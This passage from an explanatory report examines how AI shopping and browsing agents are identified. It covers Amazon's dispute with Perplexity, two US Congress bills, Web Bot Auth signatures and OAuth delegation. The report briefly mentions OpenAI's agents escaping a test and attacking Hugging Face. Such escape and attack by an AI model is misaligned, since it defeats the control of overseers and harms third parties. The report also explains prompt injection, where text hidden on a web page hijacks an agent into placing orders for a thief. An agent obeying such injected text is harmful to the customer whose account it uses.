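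The court also left Amazon free to "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service". Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and customers agree to those conditions when they open an account. If the Assistant breaks them, Ana may be the one who has breached a contract, and Amazon has her address. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asked whether Amazon could now sue users. It would be simpler for Amazon to close their accounts. The court expressly set aside the question of tort law, so Perplexity could still face other claims, possibly including one that it induced customers to break their contracts.

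Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on September 21 that relies on contract law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns whether those servers contact Amazon directly, it challenges the fact on which the August ruling rests. The trial court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint.

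The evening before the filing, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. In a popup, Amazon told Muse's users that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating its Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Amazon recognised Muse without a label and blocked it without a court order, so labels may be useful mainly for catching agents that are harder to detect, as Comet was after its update.

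### A shop's interest and a browser's freedom

In its original complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon claimed a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers". Its best argument is security. Criminals can hide text on a web page that an agent mistakes for its user's instructions, a trick called prompt injection, and a hijacked agent could use a customer's account to order goods for a thief. If Amazon knows an agent is using the account, it can watch for this.

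Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Buy with Pro better than Comet, because a delivery app places orders as a business in its own right, while Comet's Assistant works in the account of an existing Amazon customer.

Amazon's other complaint, that agents spoil its personalised shopping experience, is weaker. Educated Guesswork, a blog by a former Mozilla employee, points out that Amazon sells prominent places in its search results. An agent can ignore those advertisements, and the customer may want it to.

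*Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (Law360, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit its agent acts no differently from a person using a web browser. People generally choose their own browser, and websites have to accept that some people will block ads or have the page read aloud. EFF warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would let websites forbid password managers and screen readers.

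Browser makers have long imitated one another in their user-agent strings, because websites often use the string to give unfamiliar browsers a worse version of a page. Chrome's string contains the names Mozilla and Safari, but it also contains Chrome's own name. Comet sent Chrome's string unchanged, without adding its own name, so it concealed more than this tradition requires.

Even an accurate string would be a poor label for an agent, because Amazon could tell from it that Ana uses Comet, but not whether she or the Assistant clicked the button. If Amazon blocked every visitor whose string contained "Comet", it would also shut out people shopping by hand. A signal that Comet sent only while the Assistant was working would fit Amazon's stated purpose better, and a cryptographic signature would make the signal harder to fake.

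Some automated tools for testing websites can't do their job if they announce themselves, because a company that recognised a test could show the testers a fairer version of its site. ProPublica's reporters used software that posed as an ordinary Amazon shopper, and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. In a study of Airbnb, also cited by EFF, researchers used automated browsers to send hosts identical enquiries under different names. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argued that journalists and researchers often have no other way to investigate platforms at this scale.

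The Comet dispute matters little for Ana's anonymity, however. Amazon already has her name, and a label would reveal only that she uses an agent. She reveals more by using the Assistant, because Perplexity receives screenshots of her shopping.

### An agent that hides the buyer

*Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a different type of agent. Suppose Ana wants a book about a stigmatised illness. If she orders it herself, the purchase links the book to her account, her card and her home. The agent would instead use its own account, pay with a single-use card number or cryptocurrency, and have the book sent to a parcel locker. It could also write the review, and to the shop it would look like any other customer.

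| How the agent buys | What the shop learns about the buyer | What the agent's provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant, in the buyer's own account | Name, address, payment details and past orders | The request and screenshots of the pages |
| Buy with Pro, in Perplexity's account | Probably a name and delivery address, but no order history | The whole order |
| The agent in *Private Again* | A parcel locker and a payment that does not lead to her | The whole order, unless the agent and its AI model run on her computer |

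The Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects Comet's design, which reveals the most to the shop. A provider that shopped from its own servers through its own account would give Ana more privacy but would have a weaker defence under the CFAA.

### Discrimination without evidence

Anonymity of this kind would make it harder for sellers to discriminate. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2012 investigation that found that the office supplies chain Staples varied its online prices with the customer's estimated location. They also cite research showing that lenders' algorithms charged Black and Latino borrowers higher interest than similar white borrowers. Such systems need some clue to who the buyer is, such as a postcode or purchase history, and an agent that starts each session with no history doesn't provide one.

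This protection depends on how well the agent hides the buyer's identity. The paper acknowledges that a device's technical fingerprint, payment data or a shipping address could give the buyer away. Even a parcel locker reveals a neighbourhood, and the goods can suggest a customer's religion, age or health. An agent would therefore reduce this type of discrimination but probably not end it.

The same anonymity makes discrimination harder to prove. A customer who claims that a shop treated her worse because of her race usually has to point to a similar customer of another race whom the shop treated better. If she claims that a neutral policy harms her group, she needs statistics about the shop's customers. American courts also expect plausible facts before she can demand the shop's records. If the customers are all anonymous agents, the shop has no such records, and she can't find the facts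 she needs to start her case.

If the disguise were perfect, the shop could not discriminate and there would be nothing to prove. The danger is that an imperfect disguise lets a pricing system infer Ana's ethnicity from her locker and her basket, but leaves no record of who she was. Tests like the Airbnb study could supply some of the missing evidence, because researchers assign the identities themselves and know which results to compare. Mukherjee and Chang give this too little weight when they conclude that the evidence "cannot exist". But such tests need software that can pass as an ordinary customer.

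The authors expect wealthy and technically skilled people to adopt privacy-protecting agents first, while sellers continue to profile everyone else. They suggest that the state could provide or subsidise these agents, much as public libraries offer free internet access. Anonymity also hinders programmes meant to help particular groups, since a lender can't direct loans to minority-owned businesses if it doesn't know who owns them.

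### Abuse and the right to refuse

An agent that can hide the purchase of an embarrassing book can also hide a purchase made with a stolen card. Mukherjee and Chang propose that agent providers keep records that only a judge can unlock. This is a form of escrowed identity, in which an identity is hidden from ordinary parties but an authority can uncover it under set conditions. Like the *Dendrite* test for anonymous speakers, it allows a name to be revealed only after someone has made a case for doing so. But thieves could steal the provider's records of its users' private purchases, and someone who runs her own agent has no provider to keep records.

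Their other proposal is to compensate fraud victims through insurance instead of trying to trace each culprit. This could work for a shop that loses the price of a kettle, but it does nothing about a buyer who pays honestly for something dangerous, such as the ingredients of a poison.

Mukherjee and Chang expect retailers to refuse agents that hide the customer's identity, because the shop would still earn its margin on each sale but lose the value of the customer's data. Under current American law, a shop can generally ban agents in its terms or demand proof that a customer is human. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this freedom should have limits. They say a ban on agents restores the shop's ability to discriminate, and they compare such a ban to the pass laws that once required free Black Americans to carry papers.

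The comparison is weak. A person without papers could be jailed or sold into slavery, while a customer whose agent is turned away can shop by hand or go elsewhere. The legal argument is also difficult. The federal public accommodations law they cite forbids refusing customers because of race, colour, religion or national origin, and using an agent is not one of those grounds. The law covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but not most shops. Some state laws are broader, though a court would still have to accept that banning software discriminates against people.

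### Whether a label would end the anonymity

Nature disclosure could stop the agent in *Private Again* from working, even though it would not tell a shop who Ana is. The agent works only because the shop can't distinguish it from other customers. Once it announces itself, the shop can refuse the order, and Ana then has to buy the book herself, from an account with her name on it, or do without.

Not every shop would refuse agents. A small bookseller may be glad of the order, and a shop with no use for customer profiles loses nothing by serving an agent. Refusal matters most when the seller is large or the goods are hard to find elsewhere. Amazon has already turned away agents, even one from a company as large as Meta.

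The disclosure laws now in force mostly don't require a shopping agent to identify itself. The EU's Article 50(1) doesn't cover an agent that deals only with a shop's ordering software, and California's bot law is hard to apply to a customer who pays the full price. For now, the requirement comes mainly from the shops' own terms.

A legislature could require shopping agents to identify themselves as software and still protect Ana by limiting the grounds on which shops may refuse them. The law might let a shop turn away an agent that commits fraud, overloads the site or reserves forty tables and leaves them empty, but not one that only withholds its user's name. Shops would then get the warning they need for security, and Ana could still buy her book anonymously. Without such a limit, shops can block agents for disclosing that they are software, which gives the agents' makers a reason to keep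 sending Chrome's user-agent string.

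## Two bills in the US Congress on identifying agents

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Comet had a duty to tell Amazon that an agent was shopping. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills that would create such duties. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would penalise people who send undisclosed software to websites. The AI AGENT Act would give people a right to send an agent to the largest platforms if whoever runs the agent registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Under a June draft of that bill, even a person who builds an agent for her own errands would have to register.

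Neither bill is close to becoming law. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act as H.R. 9915 on July 23 with two co-sponsors, one from each party. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which was still the last recorded action on September 23, according to *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on July 21. The official record lists no co-sponsors and shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee (*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, U.S. Senate, 2026). Neither committee appears to have acted since. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although members could reintroduce them in the next.

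### What H.R. 9915 prohibits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) forbids anyone to send a "stealth bot" to a website in a way reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" the site's technical or commercial operation. It also forbids anyone to intentionally disguise a bot as a person if the bot's use is connected with generative AI, even if the bot does the site no harm.

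The definition of a bot covers software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website. Its examples include clients and user agents, terms engineers also use for ordinary browsers. Because the definition does not mention automation, it seems to include Chrome even when a person makes every click. California's law, by contrast, covers only accounts whose activity is substantially not the result of a person.

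A bot counts as a stealth bot if it does not disclose its identity and purpose when it requests access, in a format that the site's operator can read. This includes a bot that sends a false user-agent string, or one that doesn't say what it will do with the page, such as index it for a search engine, train an AI model on it or use it to answer a question. Read literally, the definition also covers Chrome, which gives its name but not its purpose.

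People could still browse lawfully, because one reader rarely burdens a website. A lawyer could argue, on a literal reading, that someone who blocks a newspaper's advertisements burdens its commercial operation by costing it money, but the FTC would be unlikely to bring such a case and a court unlikely to accept it. Congress could remove the problem by limiting the definition to software that visits websites without a person directing each visit.

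The bill requires a bot to identify itself and does not mention the person who runs it. If the name of the software is enough, an agent can comply without exposing anyone. If "identity" includes whoever is responsible for the software, the bill requires operator disclosure, and anyone who runs their own agent would be named. The phrase "identify itself" supports the narrower reading. The bill gives the FTC no power to issue regulations, so the courts would have to settle the question.

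A statement of purpose can also reveal information about the user. "Answering a user's question" reveals little, but the bill asks for the bot's "specific nature and purpose". If an agent told a law firm's website that it was comparing custody lawyers for a mother in Tampa, it would disclose a good deal about her even without giving her name.

Each violation could cost up to $53,000, adjusted for inflation. The FTC could sue for the penalty, and state attorneys general could seek court orders and damages on behalf of their residents. The bill would give websites no right to sue, and it does not define a single violation. If each page copied counts as one, copying 1,000 pages could cost $53 million. Anyone who "directs" a stealth bot would also be liable. Brown points out that this affects companies that buy data from a vendor, and it could also affect a person who tells a commercial agent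 where to go.

### The publishers' case

The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for American news publishers, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. The alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* argues that disclosure would let publishers block unwanted bots and would be a first step towards a working market for news content. A publisher that can't tell which visits come from an AI company can't sell that company a licence or refuse it access.

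The traffic also costs money. In Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?*, publishers said that millions of bot visits had overloaded their servers. People Inc., a magazine publisher, used to block about 2,100 user agents. When it decided to block all bots, the number rose to more than 30,000. Together, these user agents account for tens of millions of attempts to copy its pages each day.

Publishers say they can't solve this with technical defences. *Stop the Bad Bots*, a San Saba News op-ed that the Alliance offers its members to print, describes bots that pass as humans. It also describes foreign operators who route their traffic through hijacked home devices, which makes their bots look like household readers to the newspaper.

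A legal duty would help against AI companies with offices and assets in the United States, which would risk a large penalty by sending a false user-agent string. It would help much less against the foreign operators in the op-ed, because the FTC would first have to find them. The FTC could use the network address in the newspaper's records to get the family's name from their internet provider, but it would still know nothing about who ran the bot.

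New York's legislature has passed a state bill that would make it easier to identify anonymous people. EFF and other civil society groups warn in a letter that it would let media outlets obtain subpoenas to identify the source of unidentified automated traffic "without any showing of misconduct or actual injury". Under *Dendrite*, a company that wants an anonymous critic's name must first produce evidence of a valid claim. New York's bill would presumably also expose some human readers whose browsing only looked automated. H.R. 9915 has no such subpoena provision and leaves enforcement to public officials.

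### Journalists, price audits and security research

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, has defended automated access to websites in general. According to Brown, he points out that bots have long indexed pages for search engines, tested sites for security flaws and accessibility, compared prices and archived pages. Re:Create, a coalition that campaigns on copyright, objects to the federal legislation specifically. It argues that some journalists need tools they can use without alerting the subject of an investigation, for example when investigating personalised prices or discriminatory algorithms.

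Price audits also need such tools. A researcher requests the same product page from a rich district and a poor one, with and without a purchase history, and compares the prices. This works only if the shop doesn't recognise the researcher, as with the tests of Amazon and Airbnb. EFF argues more broadly that anonymous crawling enables some of the most beneficial uses of the open web.

The burden rule leaves room for much of this work. A reporter who loads 200 product pages in a week puts no noticeable strain on a large shop's servers. It is less clear whether she burdens the shop's commercial operation, since it may lose customers if she reports that it charges poor districts more. The better reading is that the access itself must cause the burden, because the bill refers to access "in a manner" likely to do so, and publication is not part of the access.

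The California Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee had sent emails criticising Intel to thousands of its workers. The court held that he had not trespassed on the company's computers, because the emails neither damaged them nor impaired their functioning, and Intel's dislike of the content did not matter. But H.R. 9915 adds the words "burden" and "commercial", and a shop's lawyers would argue that Congress must have meant them to cover more than damage to computers. A small newsroom might drop the investigation rather than risk $53,000 per violation.

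Security researchers have less protection from the burden rule. A tester hired by the company can disclose everything in the contract. An independent researcher may strain a site while looking for flaws without permission, and the bill has no exception for good faith.

The disguise rule has no burden condition that could answer the objection. The ProPublica reporters whose software posed as an ordinary Amazon shopper deliberately used the kind of disguise the rule forbids. The rule would not have applied to them because it requires a connection with generative AI, but that requirement protects fewer reporters each year. If a newsroom repeated the investigation with an AI agent, a single disguised visit could violate the rule. A conventional program that posed as a shopper could also violate it by passing the pages it collected to an AI model for sorting.

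The drafters presumably mentioned generative AI so that the rule would cover only AI companies, but reporters and researchers now use the same models. Congress could answer most of the objections by applying the burden condition to both rules and limiting it to substantial technical harm. Publishers would then keep a remedy against crawlers that overload their servers, but not against a company that copies their articles slowly and under a false name.

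### A right to send an agent

The Amazon dispute showed that a shop can use an agent's disclosure to turn it away. Warner's bill would address this by limiting the grounds on which the largest platforms may refuse an agent. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) describes the hope behind the bill, which is that independent agents could help people find better deals and get past manipulative design on platforms that now control what they see.

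The U.S. Senate discussion draft of June 29 applies to platforms that have had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. If Ana wanted to send an agent to one of them, it would work as follows:

1. The agent's provider registers with the FTC. The draft allows the FTC to accept the provider's own statement that it meets the terms, and gives the FTC or an approved certification body 180 days to evaluate it.
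2. Ana authorises the agent to do certain things on the platform, such as buy goods, post or change her account settings.
3. The agent contacts the platform through an interface that the platform must maintain for agents. Its request must be verifiable, meaning that the platform can check that it really comes on behalf of a user.
4. If Ana changes her mind, she revokes the permission, and the platform must learn of this promptly so that it can shut the agent out.

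The draft leaves the details of verification to the FTC and to technical standards that NIST, another federal agency, would identify or write. It does not require an agent to say that it is an AI, but an agent that enters through an interface for agents has already disclosed this.

In return for access, the agent owes its user duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. It may not benefit itself at her expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her instructions. It may use her data only for the task she gave it, never for advertising or profiling. It must keep records of what it does and show them to her on request, although she can have them deleted. It may not pass her authority to another company's AI without her specific permission. No contract can waive these duties.

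A platform could refuse an agent on only a few grounds:

- The provider has not registered.
- The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity.
- The user has revoked her consent.
- The agent fails privacy or security standards that the platform has filed with the FTC and that a threat to the platform or its users' data makes reasonably necessary. The platform must give reasons and time to fix the problem, which the draft provisionally sets at 14 days. The provider can appeal to the FTC.

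A platform could also set reasonable limits on traffic and charge for use above them. The list does not allow it to refuse an agent merely because the agent ignores advertisements or withholds its user's legal name. Amazon would need a reason on the list to do what it did to Muse. But the agent gets access on the same terms as its user, so a network that requires real names from everyone could still require Ana's. A platform might also try to demand identity checks as a security standard, and the FTC would have to decide whether a real threat made them necessary.

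Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user, which is how Comet's Assistant works. The draft makes registration a condition of using the new interface and does not clearly prohibit agents that stay outside it. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* describes a stricter rule, under which only registered agents could act on large platforms. It justifies this rule by citing the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app presented as a personality quiz collected Facebook users' data.

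When he introduced the bill, Warner also cited the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out that month on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the incident shows the value of registration and of records that others can audit. But registration would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agents had escaped from a test and were not requesting access on behalf of a user.

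### Registering a home-made agent

The June draft defines a provider as any entity that operates or offers agents of this kind, including a user who runs one solely on her own behalf. If Ana assembled an agent from free software, she would have to register with a federal agency before the agent could use the interface.

It is unclear whether S. 5051 keeps this clause. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the bill assumes consumers will get their agents from third-party providers. Neither its analysis nor the bill summary in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) mentions people who run their own agents. This does not show that Warner dropped the clause, since a summary could easily omit such a small part of a definition.

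The clause would help Ana by letting her, as a provider, insist on access and appeal a refusal, which she can't do now. It also closes a loophole, because a company that ran 10,000 fake accounts could otherwise claim that each belonged to a hobbyist with her own agent. But other parts of the draft were plainly not written for someone who is both the provider and the user of an agent. Ana would owe a duty of loyalty to herself, and would have to keep records of her agent's actions and provide them to herself on request.

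The draft does not say what a person must put on the registration form, or whether anyone else could read it. It requires the FTC to publish platforms' security standards and their reports on agents they have refused, with personal details removed from the reports. It contains no similar instruction about the register. The Office of Senator Mark Warner calls the register a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents", which suggests a list that people can consult before choosing a provider. Platforms would also need some way to check that an agent is on it.

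A public list of companies would expose nobody, but an entry for Ana might contain her name and home address. The draft leaves in force the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts what federal agencies may disclose about individuals. But the Act has exceptions, including one for uses that an agency has announced in advance. A clause barring the FTC from publishing the names of people who run agents for themselves would protect Ana more reliably.

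Even a confidential register would give the government a list of people whose agents speak for them, because the draft covers posts as well as purchases. The Supreme Court struck down the canvassers' permits in *Watchtower* and the confidential donor list in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*. The government could answer that Ana doesn't need to register to speak, since she can post by hand. Registration only gives her agent a right to enter private websites that could otherwise refuse it. *Watchtower* was substantially different because canvassers without a permit could not go door to door at all. The government's answer would be weaker for someone whose disability makes posting by hand difficult.

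Warner's draft requires proof that a user has authorised the agent, and it asks NIST for standards to verify the identity of the agent, not of the person. According to Warner's July summary, an agent must likewise make clear to websites that it has "valid authorization". A platform could check this by confirming that the permission came from the account "Marigold", without learning who Marigold is. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the draft contains no such duty.

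The FTC could still link agents to legal identities when it writes the rules. If it accepts home-made agents without checking who owns them, a company with 10,000 fake accounts could register them under the names of 10,000 invented hobbyists. To prevent this, the FTC would have to ask each owner for proof that they exist, and the most familiar proof is an identity document.

### One pseudonymous user under both bills

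Suppose Ana's home-made agent reads news articles for her and posts comments on a large social network, where she is known only as Marigold. H.R. 9915 would apply wherever the agent went. The AI AGENT Act would matter mainly on the network, because few newspapers meet its threshold of 50 million American subscribers.

| | H.R. 9915 | June draft of the AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Any website | Platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers |
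| What Ana has to disclose | The agent's identity and purpose, to each site | Her registration details, to the FTC; her agent's registration and authorisation, to the platform |
| Whether she must give her legal name | The text does not say so | The text does not say so; the FTC's form might |
| Whether the site must admit the agent | No | Yes, unless a listed ground for refusal applies |

At a newspaper's website, the agent could send a user-agent string such as "Marigold Reader, summarises articles for one person". This would probably satisfy H.R. 9915 without naming Ana, but no other agent would use that string, so it would link her visits to different sites. She would be safer using the name of the free software she built the agent from, because thousands of other people's agents might use the same name. Either way, the newspaper could block the agent.

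She might prefer to disclose nothing. One person's agent hardly burdens a newspaper's servers, so she might not violate the burden rule, although the newspaper could argue that she was avoiding its advertisements. Copying Chrome's user-agent string, as Comet did, would be riskier. Because her agent runs on generative AI, passing it off as a human reader would violate the disguise rule even if it opened only one article.

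Under the draft, the social network would have to admit Ana's agent, but only after she had registered. If the register were public and listed her name, the network could look up the registration and find out that Marigold was Ana. If the FTC kept the names private, the network might see only a number. But if her agent used the same number at a large shop that knows her address, that number could still link Marigold to Ana.

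If she used a company's agent instead, the company would register, and she would share its registration with its other customers. The draft therefore gives people who build their own agents less anonymity than people who buy one, even though some may build their own to keep their data away from companies. The FTC could reduce this disadvantage by giving home-made agents a different number for each platform, or by letting the makers of free software register on behalf of everyone who runs it.

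## Signed requests and identifiers for AI agents

A law can require an agent to identify itself, but a user-agent string is only text, and software can easily send another program's, as Comet did. Engineers are now building identifiers that websites can check. The most advanced scheme, Web Bot Auth, lets an operator sign each request its agent sends. Some other designs prove that a particular person authorised the agent, while others prove only that somebody has vouched for it.

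The idea of giving AI systems identifiers goes back to "IDs for AI Systems" (2024), in which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an ID for each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information about it, such as its safety certifications. Chan and colleagues pointed out that when an AI system causes harm, people may not know whom to investigate or whom to call to shut it down. The Philadelphia police had this problem in July. Chan's group thought IDs were most justified for systems that make payments or contact real people.

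A session ID that expires when the session ends does little to link the tasks an agent does for one person. Web Bot Auth identifies the operator's whole service, which is broader and lasts longer than a session.

### How Web Bot Auth works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the protocol. Thibault Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major works for Google.

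The protocol uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones. Suppose Ana's software company runs its booking agent on its own servers, and the restaurant takes reservations on its website:

1. The company creates the keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
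2. Ana asks for a table, and the agent prepares a request to the restaurant's site.
3. The agent adds a line called Signature-Agent, which gives the company's web address. It also adds the time, an expiry time and a code that shows which key it is using.
4. The agent signs these details, together with the restaurant's domain name, and sends the request.
5. The restaurant's server, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.

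The restaurant then knows that the request was signed with a key listed on the company's website. It can use that site's address to count, limit or block the company's requests.

Willison examined a signed request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025. Its user-agent string identified it as Chrome, but its Signature-Agent header gave chatgpt.com, and the signature expired after an hour. Meunier and Major explain that software built on Chrome's engine may need to present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly, but can still use the signature to distinguish its traffic. Comet could also have signed its requests to Amazon's site while presenting itself as Chrome.

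### Why a signature is harder to forge

A fraudster can copy the company's Signature-Agent line as easily as a user-agent string, but he can't produce a signature that matches the company's public key. If he signs with his own key, he has to give the web address where he publishes the matching public key, and the restaurant sees that address instead of the company's.

Someone could post a company's public key on their own website. Jonathan Hoyland raised this risk at a working group meeting in November 2025, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The current draft addresses it by requiring sites to check the key and the web address as a pair.

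The smallest permitted signature covers the restaurant's domain but not the particular page, so anyone who intercepts one request can reuse its signature on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the content. Without one, a dishonest intermediary could change the number of guests in a booking and the signature would still be valid. If a thief steals the private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its directory and wait for websites to refresh their copies.

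### What a signature leaves unproved

A valid signature is not evidence of good conduct. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then start again under a new domain if sites block the first. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. The group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), also rules out tracking particular bots or assigning them reputations.

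The signature doesn't tell the restaurant anything about the principal, Ana, either, because the charter excludes authentication of the end user. Web Bot Auth therefore couldn't satisfy paragraph 31 of the European Commission's guidelines. It also wouldn't replace the notice under Article 50(1), because a server reads the signature and the restaurant's staff may never see it. It fits H.R. 9915 better, since an agent can add a signed statement of its purpose, although the charter leaves the vocabulary for such statements to others.

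Meunier and Major write that a site can't infer from a missing signature that the sender is automated, human or trying to hide.

People who run their own agents get less from the protocol. Ana can blend in with other users by sending only the name of her free software, but she can't safely share a signing key with them. If the software's makers gave every user the same private key, anyone who downloaded the program, including a fraudster, could sign as any other user. Ana needs her own key, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track that person. She could publish a separate key under a pseudonym for each site, but a site has little reason to trust an address it has never seen.

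It is also unclear whether the group's work is meant for her. In a July 2025 discussion of a draft charter, David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said the draft excluded an agent running on a laptop, according to IETF minutes (2025). The final charter covers agents that act for end users and does not repeat that exclusion.

### Who signs and who checks

The working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on September 1, 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). It is still a draft, although under the group's charter a finished specification was due to reach the IETF's steering group by April.

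Large companies started using the protocol before then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* tells website operators that the browser signs its requests, so they can let it through their firewalls. In May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its agent's signatures. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the agent signs only some of its requests and that sites should also keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings. *Web Bot Auth directory*, a page by the software vendor Lumar, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among the companies verifying signatures. It also reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs requests by default.

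Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* shows what a site can look up about a signed agent. It lists OpenAI as the operator and classifies access as "intermediary", which means end users can control the agent. A site can tell from this that an end user may be behind the request, but not who that user is.

Some companies want to verify more than the source of a request. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* contrasts Web Bot Auth, which proves where a request comes from, with KYA ("Know Your Agent"), a protocol meant to prove who is behind an agent and why it is acting. Akamai sees the same goal in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay. If "who" means the customer, these schemes disclose the agent's principal rather than its operator.

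### Passing a person's authority to an agent

The operator's signature is not enough for some errands. If Ana wants her agent to change a reservation in her account with the restaurant, the restaurant needs to know that she has allowed this. She could give the agent her password, but then the restaurant couldn't tell them apart, and the agent could do anything she can. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, South (2025) argues that delegation should replace this kind of impersonation. The agent would prove what Ana has allowed it to do, and the restaurant could still tell it apart from her.

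The main tool is OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. It would work like this for the reservation:

1. The agent sends Ana to a login page run by the restaurant or by a login service that it trusts.
2. Ana logs in there, so the agent never sees her password, and the page lists what the agent is asking to do.
3. If she agrees, the login service issues a token, a piece of data that might allow the agent to change reservations until midnight but not to see her payment card.
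4. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the restaurant checks it each time.
5. Ana can revoke the token without changing her password.

An ordinary token may not show whether a user or their agent is using it. South wants "on-behalf-of" tokens that identify both. In "Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" (2025), South, Samuele Marro and colleagues had proposed three tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links them and sets the agent's limits. They also suggested translating a user's plain-language instructions into exact permissions that someone can later audit.

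Delegation doesn't have to reveal Ana's name. Existing standards let a login service give each website a different identifier for the same person. The restaurant could then recognise her next month, but it couldn't match its records with the fertility clinic's. The login service could still link the two sets of records if it issued both tokens, and it may have her name on record.

South expects the consent screens to become a problem, because people with many agents may face thousands of requests and start approving them without reading. Broader permissions would reduce the number of screens but give each agent more power than it needs for its task. Agents that operate web pages directly avoid the screens. Comet's Assistant, for example, needs no token from Amazon because it works in a browser where Ana is already logged in.

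### The gaps that remain, and NIST's work

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that no existing technology or regulation closes five gaps. One is that if Ana asks her agent to book a table, a token can show that she allowed the booking but not that the agent booked what she meant. Another appears when agents delegate to other agents. If Ana's agent asks a second agent to compare restaurants and a third to reserve the table, each should have no more authority than the one before it, but no deployed standard lets the restaurant verify the whole chain back to Ana.

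A third gap is that an attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection without changing its credentials. The paper also lists weak governance and enforcement, and the difficulty of keeping such systems running. Practice is well behind the proposals. The paper cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys, so a log can't show which agent did what.

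Some proposals for closing these gaps would tie agents more closely to people. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity that combines an agent's model, behaviour and keys with an accountable human. *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes starting each delegation chain with a biometric check of an identified person, whose name stays hidden until somebody with authority releases it. This form of escrowed identity would help investigators, but every principal would have to be identified first, as under a rule that names principals in advance.

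NIST, the US standards institute, took up agent identity in 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper with five focus areas. Otsuka and colleagues think the paper's direction is sound but note that it gives no implementation guidance, so companies can't yet derive specific controls from it. NIST's choices could matter a good deal to Ana because the June draft of Warner's bill relies on the institute's standards for verifying agents.

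### Tokens that the issuer cannot recognise

A blind token gives the restaurant less information than an operator's signature does. It shows that an issuer has approved the holder, but neither the restaurant nor the issuer can tell which holder it is. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, is the best-known system of this type. Researchers developed it partly for people who use Tor or VPNs, because websites kept making them solve puzzles to prove they were not bots.

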